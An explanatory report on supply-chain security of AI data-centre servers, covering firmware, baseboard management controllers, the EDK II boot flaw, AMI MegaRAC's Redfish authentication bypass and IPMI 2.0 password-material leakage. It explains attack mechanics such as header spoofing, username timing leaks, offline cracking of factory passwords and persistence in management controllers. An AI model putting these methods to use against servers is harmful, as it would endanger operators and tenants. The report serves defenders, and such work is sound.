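# Supply-chain security of AI data centres: hardware, firmware, cloud components and remote management

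## How servers in an AI data centre are built and managed

An AI data centre houses servers that train and run AI models. These differ from ordinary servers mainly in having accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA is their largest maker. The company that operates the data centre usually makes little of this equipment. It buys servers from firms that buy circuit boards, drives and power supplies from others, and nearly every part comes with software from its maker. Supply-chain security means making sure that the parts, and the updates they receive for years afterwards, do what the buyer thinks they do.

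Much of that work concerns firmware, which is software that is stored on a hardware component and runs before or beneath the operating system. Virus scanners and most other security tools run on top of the operating system, so they do not check the firmware for intruders.

### One server and its rack

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a useful example of an AI server. It stands 44 centimetres high in its rack, the steel frame that holds servers and switches, and NVIDIA lists its weight as up to 142 kilograms. Two Intel processors run the operating system, fetch data and assign work to eight GPUs, which have 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*. The processors, their memory and the operating system make up the host. Eight network cards link the GPUs to those in other servers, because a large model needs far more GPUs than one server holds. Two data processing units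 (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, carry storage and management traffic.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the server's motherboard. It can turn the server on and off, monitor and update it, and reinstall its operating system, even when that operating system isn't running.

Almost all of these parts contain firmware, as do several others that a buyer would be unlikely to think of. The table follows the component list in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*.

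| Part | Its job | Makers on the list |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Manages the server remotely | NVIDIA releases the firmware |
| Boot firmware (BIOS) | Starts the host and loads the operating system | NVIDIA releases the firmware |
| GPUs and the switches between them | Arithmetic, and traffic among GPUs | NVIDIA |
| PCIe switches | Connect processors, GPUs and cards inside the box | Broadcom |
| Retimers | Clean up and repeat fast signals between boards | Astera Labs |
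| Ethernet cards | Ordinary network connections | Intel |
| Drives | Storage | Samsung, Micron, Kioxia |
| Power supplies | Convert the incoming current | Delta, LiteOn |

The list gives alternatives for drives and power supplies, so two servers of the same model can contain parts from different manufacturers. NVIDIA estimates that updating the motherboard components one after another takes about 85 minutes per server. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, many of the updates take effect only after a reset or a power cycle, so the operator has to clear the machine of work first. This gives an operator with thousands of such servers an ongoing reason to delay updates.

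The links between servers have firmware too. Over longer distances, data travels as light through optical fibre. At each end of the fibre, a module about the size of a finger, called a transceiver, converts between light and electrical signals. Operators update transceivers remotely, through the switch or network card that the module plugs into. NVIDIA's *Burning a Firmware Image* warns against updating every cable of an unmanaged switch at once, because the operator permanently loses contact with the switch if the links fail to come back. Buyers often choose these parts separately. For example, NVIDIA ships the B300, the successor to the B200, without network cables and refers customers to a list of supported ones.

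In the newest systems, a whole rack works as one computer. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to NVIDIA, switches pass data among the GPUs inside the rack, network cards and Ethernet switches connect one rack to the next, and data processing units (DPUs) handle infrastructure and security tasks. NVIDIA makes more of the chips in such a rack than in older servers, but many other suppliers are still involved. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain.

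### Who supplies the firmware, and who can repair it

Several companies handle a piece of firmware before it runs. A chip maker writes the code for its own chip. Specialist vendors, the best known being AMI (American Megatrends), Insyde and Phoenix, write boot firmware that many server makers adapt to their own boards. AMI also supplies firmware for BMCs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists some two dozen server makers building for the Vera Rubin generation, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro, Foxconn and Quanta. A cloud provider buys the finished machines and rents them to tenants, the customers whose work runs on them. Google Cloud, for instance, offers Vera Rubin racks as bare-metal instances, which give the tenant whole physical machines. One of the first tenants for these racks is the London startup Ineffable Intelligence.

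Fixes have to pass through the same chain. NVIDIA can fix a flaw in its GPU firmware. A vendor can fix a flaw in its BMC code, but each server maker must then build the fix into new firmware for each affected model and publish it. The cloud provider can install that firmware once it is available. Until then, it can only block the network paths an attacker would use to reach the flaw. Operators that build their own firmware from OpenBMC, an open-source project, do not have to wait for the server maker. Tenants can patch their own operating systems and applications but have little control over anything beneath them.

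Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found a flaw, made public in October 2026, in EDK II, an open-source toolkit for building the boot firmware of servers and other computers. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use the toolkit extensively, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), and the flaw had been in it for 16 years. The code that lets a machine start up over a network copied incoming error messages into a fixed-size space without limiting their length, so an oversized message could overwrite neighbouring memory. An attacker who knew the exact firmware version could exploit this to run code before the operating system loaded.

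TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* points out that after the shared toolkit was corrected, every firmware vendor still had to patch its own product and get the patch to its customers. That could take months. TechRadar, citing Ars Technica, reports that the people who found the flaw had arranged to keep it private until January 2027, but AMI published a fix and a description of the problem well before then. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most servers had received it, although TechRadar knew of no attacks.

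The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-97631. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public label of a known flaw, made up of a year and a serial number, and it lets server makers and operators be sure they mean the same flaw. A flaw usually also has a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 and above is high and 9 and above is critical. The EDK II flaw scored 9.5. The score combines how easily an attacker could use a flaw with how much damage would follow, and a high score is not evidence that anyone has used it. Makers often score flaws in their own products. NVIDIA, for example, gave 8.2 to a flaw in its GPU-monitoring software, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

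Customers sometimes find a supplier's mistakes before the supplier does. NVIDIA's security researchers analysed a widely used BMC firmware package from AMI without its source code and found 18 vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that AMI prepared patches and coordinated them across its customers. Meanwhile, NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers so that its customers would not have to wait for AMI's.

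### How a server tells a real update from a forgery

Makers fix firmware flaws by releasing new firmware, so a server needs a way to recognise forged updates. The usual method combines a hash with a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash, and changing the file changes the hash. A digital signature uses a pair of matching numbers called keys. The maker signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone else may have the public key, which can check a signature but not produce one.

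In a toy example of firmware signing, the file consists of the numbers 12, 8, 24 and 9, and its hash is the remainder when their sum is divided by 33. The sum is 53, so the hash is 20. The maker signs the file by raising 20 to the power of its private key, 7, and keeping the remainder after division by 33, which is 26. The file goes out with this signature attached. The server raises 26 to the power of the public key, 3, to get 17,576, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 20. It also hashes the file it received and gets 20, so it installs the update. If somebody changes the 8 to a 9 on the way, the file's hash becomes 21 while the signature still gives 20, and the server rejects the file.

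This toy example is easy to cheat. Raising the 8 by one and lowering the 24 by one doesn't change the sum, and anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real manufacturers use keys hundreds of digits long and hash functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it impractical to find two files with the same hash.

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is free of flaws. Boot firmware containing the 16-year-old EDK II bug passed signature checks as long as its makers signed it.

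An attacker who can replace the public key or the checking program can get any file accepted, so the checks must start from a component that the designers assume is correct, called a root of trust. The B200's firmware list includes separate root-of-trust chips for the BMC, the boot firmware and the GPU tray. In attestation, a component sends a remote party a signed report of hashes to prove which firmware it is running. One key can also be used to approve another. The B200 uses Secure Boot, a boot firmware feature that blocks any operating system without an approved signature, and in version 26.07.1 NVIDIA used its own key to approve a newer one from Microsoft.

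### What the BMC can do

Operators install most of this firmware remotely. They use out-of-band management, which means administering a server through a channel that does not depend on its operating system. The BMC makes this possible. HD Moore, who founded the security firm runZero, describes the controller as an always-on server attached to your server. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), one login gives control of the host's keyboard, screen and mouse, its power switch, its firmware updates and the drive it starts from. An administrator can therefore remotely install an operating system on a machine that has none.

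The BMC has its own processor, memory and storage, and draws power from a supply that stays on when the host is off. It starts before the host and runs until someone disconnects the mains power. The B300, for example, needs at least three of its twelve power supplies to start, and with fewer, only the BMC is available.

Two standard protocols carry the administrator's commands. The older one is IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), whose version 2.0 dates from 2004 and whose login exchange gives password material to callers before they authenticate. Redfish is the web-based standard meant to replace it. It uses the same kind of encrypted connection as a website, and administrators can use it to update the firmware of the whole server. The replacement is far from complete, and the B200 supports both protocols. When Moore scanned the public internet for management devices in 2026,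 126,151 answered, 84,765 of them offering Redfish and 40,634 offering IPMI. More than a fifth of the total were probably decoys set up to attract attackers, but the rest were real equipment, which security agencies advise never exposing to the public internet.

All this makes the BMC attractive to an intruder. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that an intruder could, for example, switch off protections such as Secure Boot, tamper with data on attached drives, or spread malicious code or disruptive commands across a network. NVIDIA's researchers, with control of a BMC, were able to turn off Secure Boot by writing to the chip that stores the host's boot settings.

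Operators usually respond to a break-in by wiping the server and reinstalling the operating system. This does not remove an intruder from the BMC, because the installer writes to the host's drives, while the BMC's firmware, settings and user accounts are on a separate memory chip. Replacing the drives does not help for the same reason. Updating the BMC's firmware may also fail to remove the intruder, because the BMC usually installs its own updates and reports its own version number, so a compromised BMC can skip the update and report success.

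In December 2021 the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz described a real case of this: iLOBleed, a malicious program that hid in the management controllers of HP servers and that attackers had used to erase the drives of Iranian organisations (The Record, *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*). Security Affairs reported that it had been in use since 2020 and survived reinstallation of the operating system, and Moore notes that it faked firmware upgrades. HPE (2022) stated that the vulnerability affected only iLO 4, the fourth generation of its controller, and that a patch had been available since 2017. Such a patch keeps out new attackers, but an intruder who already controls the updates may block it. An owner who suspects this has to rewrite the memory chip with external equipment or replace the part. Replacement is easier on the B300, where the BMC sits on a removable module.

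Gaining access to a server and keeping that access are separate problems for an attacker, but news reports tend to conflate them. TechRadar suggested that reinstalling the system or changing the drive would not help against the EDK II flaw. Infobae reported more carefully that code entering through the flaw runs once, and that the attacker needs a further step to install something that persists.

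### What an intruder could take or break

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the most valuable thing on these machines and are easy to copy. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying to train it. Tenants' data, including what their users type into a model, passes through the same processors and memory.

An attacker may also want to do damage. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a vulnerability in computing hardware could corrupt a model during training and then affect every application built on that model. The paper presents this as a chain of dependencies and does not base it on a measured incident. Simply stopping the hardware would also be expensive for its owner. In four scans between March and May 2026, researchers at the firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs on servers whose monitoring pages were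 open to the internet. They valued the GPUs at $100 million, or roughly $8,000 each, including some consumer cards. Google Cloud's Vera Rubin clusters can grow to tens of thousands of GPUs at one location, and a failure there leaves the whole investment idle. The servers in such a cluster also share management networks, so one compromised BMC may give an attacker a way into others. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* makes this point about GPU clouds in particular.

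### Three routes in

**Alteration before delivery.** Somebody in a factory, a warehouse or the second-hand trade can change a part before the buyer receives it. Moore gives a counterfeit component and a used riser card (a small board that holds expansion cards) as examples. He found that nothing on the internal connection between a server's parts and its BMC checks whether a part is genuine. Software packages are an easier target than hardware, because an attacker who takes over one publisher's account can reach everybody who installs the next version, while tampering with hardware requires physical access to each batch.

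**An exposed or abused management channel.** This can happen even when the equipment is exactly what the maker shipped. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), observed that operators often overlook strong BMC passwords, firmware updates and the separation of management traffic from other traffic. Large installations do plan for separation; NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, for instance, specifies dedicated switches for out-of-band management. But separation can fail because some motherboards let the BMC share the host's network port, Moore explains, which puts the BMC behind access rules written only for the server. Customers can also expose services themselves. The cloud provider Voltage Park confirmed to Lava that its customers had installed all 71 of the exposed GPU-monitoring services found on its machines.

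A server can inherit a flaw from a supplier without any tampering or carelessness by its operator. Honest firms ship the flawed code under valid signatures, and the flaw reaches every product that contains that code. Buying from several server brands may add little safety if the same vendor wrote the firmware for all of them. For example, AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware runs in servers sold under many other companies' names, whereas Dell's iDRAC and HPE's iLO run in those companies' own servers. runZero's 2026 *Lights Out BMC Research* reported vulnerabilities in eight families of BMC firmware and related management software.

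## The MegaRAC flaw: one supplier's firmware in many makers' servers

In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium described a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let anyone who could reach a server's management interface become its administrator without a password. The flaw was in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, which runs in many brands of server. Eclypsium had reported an earlier set of MegaRAC flaws in 2022. H-ISAC (2022), which circulates security warnings among hospitals, then listed 15 companies in its bulletin, including AMD, Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Quanta.

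Eclypsium sells tools for finding firmware flaws, which gives it a reason to stress how bad they are. But AMI, the supplier, registered this flaw itself and also scored its severity at 10.0, according to the public record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025). Eclypsium calculated a score of 10.0 for a server whose Redfish interface faces the internet and 9.4 for one that an attacker can reach only from a neighbouring network.

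### A login check that took the sender's word

Administrators connect to a BMC's Redfish interface over the management network. Software on the host connects through an internal link on the motherboard, which works like a tiny private network with its own address. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* explained in July 2023 that MegaRAC had two settings for this link. One required callers to log in with a password, and the other let them in without one if the request really came from the internal address.

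The password-free setting is safe only if the BMC can reliably tell requests from the host apart from requests from the network. MegaRAC did this by reading headers, the labelled lines of text sent with every web request. The sender writes most of these headers. In 2023 Eclypsium found that an outsider could set certain headers to make a network request look like it came from the host (CVE-2023-34329). On a server shipped with the password-free setting, the outsider could then create an administrator account.

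AMI's patch stopped that forgery. But Eclypsium's researchers found that the patched check still depended on a header the sender could influence, and they got past it in a slightly different way.

An analogy shows how the flaw works. An office clerk opens a safe for any letter that comes from inside the building. The front desk writes each letter's origin on the envelope, after anything already written there, but the clerk reads only the first word. A visitor writes "inside" on an envelope and hands it in. The desk adds "street" after it, and the clerk opens the safe.

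In MegaRAC, the web server recorded a request's true origin, but the Redfish program behind it never got as far as reading it. Vlad Babkin, the Eclypsium researcher who found the flaw, said it arose because the two programs processed the header differently. Testing either program alone would probably have missed it. A safer design would distinguish callers by something the sender can't set, such as the physical connection on which the request arrived, or would require a password from everyone.

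Eclypsium could not say whether AMI's 2023 patch had been incomplete or whether a change elsewhere in the firmware had introduced the new flaw. The two flaws are closely related. Eclypsium later released a test script for each, and Paul Asadoorian, a colleague of Babkin's, said that essentially only one line differs between the scripts.

### How Eclypsium came to be looking

The research began after ransomware attackers broke into Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and servers, and posted its confidential files online, including source code belonging to AMI. Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022. The attackers had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, but Eclypsium's researchers found it by guessing the file's name. They searched the code for flaws because they assumed criminals might be doing the same, and reported what they found to AMI.

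By early 2023 they had published five flaws, including a default account that gave full control of the BMC. In July 2023 they added CVE-2023-34329 and CVE-2023-34330. The second was a developers' function that ran any code sent to it, and AMI had left it switched on in finished products. Together the two flaws let an outsider run programs on the BMC. CSA Singapore's government warning *Critical Vulnerabilities in AMI MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2023) confirms both flaws and their combined effect.

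The 2025 flaw gave attackers somewhat less access. It let them into the BMC's web interface as administrators but did not by itself let them run code on the controller. Administrator rights are still enough to control the host.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms the flaw on three devices, with evidence of varying strength. The researchers most thoroughly tested the HPE Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing. They attacked its firmware versions 1.09 and 1.13 on a physical machine and in QEMU, a program that imitates hardware so that firmware can run without it. They tested version 1.17, then the newest, only in QEMU, and did the same for one Asus server. For a device from ASRock Rack, they used static analysis, reading the code without running it.

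Emulation is good evidence for this kind of flaw because the login check is ordinary software and should behave the same way on real hardware. Static analysis is weaker evidence because it can miss a setting that blocks the attack in practice. Eclypsium also claimed that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers, based on which ones were known to use AMI's firmware. Several of them later confirmed the flaw in their own products.

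Eclypsium also found roughly 1,000 possibly vulnerable controllers exposed to the public internet. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110, inferring the firmware from AMI's certificates, but could not determine which had the fix.

### From AMI's fix to the server

AMI reserved a CVE number on 28 November 2024, then disclosed the flaw and published fixed versions of MegaRAC on 11 March 2025. Eclypsium published its technical account a week later. Server makers still had to pass on the fix.

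HPE responded quickly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) recorded an HPE notice for the XD670 on 11 March, the same day as AMI's, with the fix in version 1.19. Press reports date the notice to 20 March, which may be the date of a later edition. *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025), from the news aggregator Cyware, dates the repaired firmware to 29 January. That may only be when HPE built the file, because Eclypsium still treated 1.17 as the latest version when it wrote its account.

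Others took longer. Lenovo's patch appears to have come out on 17 April, 37 days after AMI's, according to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025). Asus's updates for four motherboards appeared the following week, although the files were dated March. The Asus server that Eclypsium tested was not among the four models listed in TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*. Gigabyte's server business, Giga Computing, posted its notice on 25 April and promised that updated firmware "will be available" on its product pages.

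That notice, GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), lists four repaired versions. The right one depends on the BMC chip model, the type of video port and whether the processor is Arm-based. One of them is 13.06.01, while AMI's own repaired version is 13.5. An inventory script that compares these versions as decimal numbers would report the repaired server as vulnerable.

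Owners had trouble finding out whether they were affected, because makers number their firmware as they like, sometimes separately for each model, and some redesign the web page so that it no longer looks like AMI's. Babkin advised owners to assume that every BMC is vulnerable or to test each one by trying the attack. With a machine-readable parts list, an owner could have seen which servers contain MegaRAC, though not necessarily whether the maker's version included the fix.

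Buyers also could not tell from the brand alone whether equipment ran MegaRAC. Dell told customers that its servers were safe because they use iDRAC, but Eclypsium staff pointed to some Dell network switches that run MegaRAC. HPE uses iLO in its mainstream ProLiant servers but MegaRAC in its Cray and Apollo lines. AMI's bulletin also covered a second flaw, in boot firmware, and Supermicro's notice about the bulletin, *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025), deals with that flaw.

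### What is known of the attacks

On 25 June 2025, 106 days after AMI's fix, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA cited "evidence of active exploitation" but did not identify any victim, attacker or method. A day earlier, in the CVE record, CISA had assessed that an attacker could automate the attack and that success would give total control.

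The listing required US civilian federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product within three weeks, by 16 July, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. On the day of the listing, many of them could not have complied by patching alone. Network World reported that server makers were still slow to pass on AMI's fix.

Eclypsium had no more information than CISA had given. In Eclypsium's *BTS #54* (2025), a podcast recorded on 2 July, Asadoorian said the firm had no evidence pointing to any group or country. He mentioned several Chinese hacking groups, but these were guesses he had asked a language model to make. He also said he wanted to know what the attackers had done after getting in, because that would show whether they had run code on the controllers.

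Eclypsium's disclosure may have contributed to the attacks. In 2023 the firm withheld the details an attacker would need, but in March 2025 it published a working demonstration a week after AMI's patch, before Lenovo or Giga Computing had announced anything. No public evidence connects the demonstration to the attacks, and a capable attacker could have found the flaw by comparing AMI's old and new firmware. Still, the server makers' delay mattered more once the method was public.

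Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that the MegaRAC flaw was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list. It was not the first BMC flaw to be attacked, since iLOBleed came years earlier. Babkin suggested two possible reasons why no BMC flaw had been listed sooner. Attackers may have found BMCs hard to reach, because large operators usually keep them off ordinary networks, or earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, because few owners monitor these controllers.

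### What NVIDIA's researchers could do with a BMC

AMI's customers were also testing MegaRAC. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented *Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023), which described a chain of about a dozen bugs they found while examining NVIDIA hardware. An attacker who began with no knowledge of a remote BMC could use the chain to put malicious firmware on the server's memory chip. Tereshkin and Zabrocki's team at NVIDIA found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware and built nine working exploits to measure what the flaws could do.

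One flaw leaked user names through timing. The BMC compared a submitted name with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so a guess with more correct leading characters took slightly longer to fail. Guessing a name of five lower-case letters blindly may take 26⁵ attempts, nearly 12 million. Someone who can time the replies can find it one letter at a time, with at most 26 attempts per letter, or 130 in total. Real timings are noisy, so each attempt needs many repetitions, but the total is still far lower than with blind guessing. With only a valid name, the team could obtain password material through IPMI and attack it offline.

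Other findings were just as basic. The firmware encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys next to them, and an interface let the team read both. The login code did not limit the length of its input, the same kind of mistake as the EDK II flaw, and an attacker could exploit it before any password check. The firmware had none of the protections that most modern operating systems use to make such mistakes harder to exploit, such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses. NVIDIA reports that exploiting the flaw "was not difficult".

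The team then used the BMC to open the server's remote screen, change its startup settings and reach a command line on the host's operating system without its password. The host's drive was unencrypted, and firmware images left on it helped them study the BMC further.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-25531* (2023), NVIDIA's own entry, describes a credentials flaw in the BMC of the DGX H100, an AI server. NVIDIA fixed it in version 23.08.07. In 2020, outside researchers had already reported a hard-coded password in AMI's BMC firmware on NVIDIA's DGX servers, and SecurityWeek noted that other vendors' products had the same weaknesses.

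### From one BMC to the rest

NVIDIA warns that a single compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting access to "an entire fleet of devices". Its published account demonstrates movement from a BMC to its own host, but reports no test of movement from one BMC to another.

Still, there are good reasons to expect it to work. MegaRAC is a small Linux system with its own network connection and a scripting language, so an attacker who can run code on it has a usable computer inside the management network. Neighbouring controllers often run identical firmware, because data centres buy servers in large batches. Wes Dobry of Eclypsium said that attacking a thousand controllers with the 2025 flaw takes the same effort as attacking one.

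Babkin showed what such an attacker could do to a single server. With about three lines of script, he used the 2023 flaws to make it shut down every ten seconds, before it could start an operating system. He did not lock administrators out of the controller but thought this would be easy to add. Eclypsium extrapolated from that one server when it described a whole data centre caught in the same loop.

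Separating the management network does not fully prevent this. In a 2018 paper, *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, Waisman and Soler described how attackers could move in either direction between a host and its BMC. They reported that, on most servers of the time, an attacker with administrator rights on the host could take over even a fully patched BMC without a password. Such an attacker can cross the internal link from an ordinary server to its BMC and reach the management network without having had access to that network from outside.

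NVIDIA recommends network isolation, prompt updates, and logging changes to firmware, settings and logins. It also tells buyers to ask vendors how they build, test and maintain BMC firmware, and to insist on the missing memory protections.

Babkin would go further and block all communication between controllers. Only a few designated gateway machines should be able to contact a BMC, and any attempt by one BMC to reach another should set off an alarm. This rule is sensible and inexpensive because a BMC has hardly any legitimate reason to contact its neighbours. Some models also let the owner switch off password-free access from the host, which may block the 2025 flaw even before a patch exists. However, closing the internal link completely can disable functions such as screen sharing.

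### Slow patches or shared code

One reading of these events is that the industry was slow to install patches. AMI had a fix ready before the flaw became public, HPE announced its own that same day, and the first public report of attacks came more than three months later. An XD670 owner who updated in March was protected against the flaw long before CISA's warning. iLOBleed fits this reading even better, because HPE's patch had been available for years.

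It fits MegaRAC less well. For several weeks many owners could not patch, however diligent they were, because their server's maker had not yet released the fix. Some will never get a fix. Babkin expects makers to leave out models whose support has ended, and the owner of such a machine can only isolate or replace it. A replacement needs checking too, since a new server may have left the factory with older firmware, and a second-hand one may carry a previous intruder's code.

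The history of fixes also suggests that the problem goes beyond slow patching. Researchers published serious MegaRAC flaws in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 flaw was a variant of one that AMI had already corrected. Installing every earlier update gave owners no protection against it.

Shared code does have an advantage. Two research teams examined one product, and the corrections were available to every company that uses it. If a dozen makers each wrote their own firmware, they would probably make a dozen sets of mistakes, with fewer people looking for them. The list of MegaRAC flaws is also long partly because researchers have examined the product closely. Eclypsium had AMI's stolen source code, and NVIDIA had the firmware in its own servers. The count alone therefore doesn't show that MegaRAC is worse than its rivals.

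Even so, shared firmware better explains why this flaw was so dangerous. One faulty comparison left many brands vulnerable at once, and the fix had to pass through an extra company to reach the people who needed it. Faster patching would shorten that delay, but a single flaw would still affect many brands. OpenBMC, the main open-source alternative, is also shared code, so a flaw in it could also affect many brands.

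Babkin asked what an operator would do if researchers found another such flaw next year and half of a new data centre turned out to have it. He added that many people are afraid to update BMCs because it can be risky. An operator can best prepare while still choosing what to buy, by planning a network on which controllers cannot reach one another, requiring a password on the internal link, and signing a contract that obliges the maker to deliver AMI's fixes within a set number of days.

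## IPMI: an old remote management protocol that gives away password material

IPMI has a weakness in its written standard, so every product that follows the standard has it too, unlike the MegaRAC flaw, which AMI could correct because the mistake was in its own code. Anyone who can reach a controller's IPMI port and name one of its users can obtain a value computed from that user's password, then work out the password on their own hardware. The security researcher Dan Farmer published the weakness, CVE-2013-4786, in 2013.

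### How the login works

An IPMI 2.0 login has four steps, which let an administrator's computer and the BMC verify each other's identity without sending the password over the network.

1. The caller and the BMC open a session, agree on algorithms and swap session numbers.
2. The caller sends a random number and a user name.
3. The BMC looks up that user's password. It replies with a random number of its own and a code computed from the password.
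4. The caller computes the same code from its own copy of the password. If the two match, the caller has reached the right machine, and it sends back a second code to show that it has the password as well.

The code is an HMAC, a hash that mixes a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can produce it. Here the key is the password, and the message consists of the session numbers, the random numbers, the server's identifier, the user name and the requested access level. The caller either chose these values or received them from the BMC, so the password is the only unknown.

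An attacker can stop after step 3, compute the code for one guessed password after another, and compare each result with the BMC's reply. Moore points out that these guesses cause no failed logins, so the BMC records none and does not lock the account.

In a toy version, passwords are whole numbers from 1 to 100. The BMC multiplies the password by the session's random number and replies with the remainder after division by 101. If the random number is 17 and the reply is 7, the attacker tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until 42, which gives 17 × 42 = 714 and a remainder of 7. The attacker has found the password after contacting the BMC only once. A real HMAC, unlike this toy, is impractical to run backwards, but guessing works in the same way.

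If the caller had to send its code first, a stranger could not get password material from the BMC by asking. Redfish avoids the problem differently. The administrator's computer sends the password through the encrypted connection, and the BMC only accepts or refuses it.

The attacker needs a valid user name. NVIDIA's researchers got one from the timing leak in MegaRAC, but this is often unnecessary because makers ship every machine with the same user name, such as ADMIN on Supermicro's servers.

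Farmer also described a mode that switches off authentication, so that a valid user name is enough to log in. Some BMCs also accept a login with an empty user name. Owners can turn off both. Of the 40,634 devices that answered IPMI in Moore's 2026 scan of the public internet, 697 opened a session without a password, 7,614 accepted a login without a user name, and 24,129 (59%) gave out password material. The true figure for password material may be higher, since a scanner gets no usable code from a device if it fails to guess a user name.

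### Why no maker can patch it

Dell told its customers that the problem is inherent in the IPMI 2.0 specification and that there is no patch, according to The Hacker News. Standard administration tools use the code that the BMC sends in step 3 to check that they have reached the right machine, so they could not log in to a controller that left it out. Later versions of the login replace the SHA-1 hash with SHA-256, but the BMC still sends its code first, so password guessing still works.

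The standard also requires a BMC to store passwords in a form it can recover, because it needs the password itself to compute the code. A well-designed website keeps only a one-way hash of each password, so a thief who copies the database still has to guess. A BMC can encrypt its stored passwords, but the key has to be somewhere on the same board. Moore found that Supermicro uses one encryption key for all its controllers of a given kind and ships that key in firmware anyone can download, whereas Lenovo keeps a separate key for each board in a secure chip.

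Network World reports that Supermicro tried to stop the leak by adding a fixed password to its firmware, but that Moore found a way to use the password to get past the login. The attempt left those servers with a second weakness, though this one is a mistake that Supermicro can correct.

### What Lava found on the internet

On 6 May 2026, researchers at Lava, the firm that had earlier counted exposed GPU servers, used the search engine Shodan to look for IPMI on the public internet and found 36,872 addresses that answered. More than 14,000 were in the United States, and most of the others were in Germany, China, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The researchers started a login with each controller but stopped before authenticating. Even so, 24,650 of the controllers (67%) sent back password material, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*.

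Lava estimated that an attacker could recover the passwords behind about a third of the captured codes by using public word lists or makers' known factory password formats. In 2,340 cases, a named account such as ADMIN or root had a password on a public list. Another 6,240 controllers, given an empty user name, returned a code that matched a weak password.

A match is strong evidence that the password is right, but Lava did not log in to check what access it gave. This matters most for the 6,240 empty usernames, since Moore notes that some controllers accept a login without a username but give it no rights. BTW Media adds that one address may serve several machines and that addresses are reassigned, so 36,872 is not a count of servers or data centres.

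Moore's scan found 24,129 leaking devices, which is a useful check on Lava's main figure of 24,650. The two counts are not fully independent, because Moore also took some of his addresses from Shodan, but each team sent its own queries and recorded the replies.

The best evidence that the problem reaches AI infrastructure comes from a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and has a published policy allowing outsiders to test its internet-facing systems. Lava tested two neighbouring addresses there. Both belonged to current Supermicro boards that still had their factory-set passwords. The researchers stopped after recovering the passwords and reported them the same day, and the provider closed the exposure. Two servers at one provider are too few to establish how common this is among GPU clouds, although Lava says it found exposed Supermicro and HPE servers at GPU providers more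 generally.

Lava also found a ransom note on the login page of an HPE iLO 4 controller. The note claimed that the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed the encryption, but somebody had clearly gained enough access to edit the page. The attacker may not have used the IPMI weakness, because iLO 4 had a separate login flaw from 2017 that Moore calls the most exploited iLO bug.

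### How long a factory password lasts

In 2013 most makers shipped all their servers with the same default password. Rapid7 (2013), a security company, listed seven makers' products and found that only HP gave each machine its own. Supermicro began doing so in November 2019, after a Californian law on connected devices made shared default passwords unacceptable, and now prints each new server's password on a sticker.

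The new passwords are unique, but they are short enough to guess. Supermicro's documentation says that each consists of exactly ten capital letters, which gives 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Lava estimates that eight GPUs running Hashcat, a common password-guessing program, could try all of them in an hour, which works out to about 40 billion guesses a second. Finding the right password would take half an hour on average.

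HPE's factory passwords have eight characters, drawn from capital letters and digits. Lava's server with eight GPUs tried them all against one captured code in 32 seconds. If the format allows all 36 letters and digits, there are 36⁸ or 2.8 × 10¹² possibilities, and the server was making about 9 × 10¹⁰ guesses a second. This is more than twice the speed implied by the one-hour estimate for Supermicro, so that estimate is probably too long. At the measured speed, the Supermicro search would take less than half an hour.

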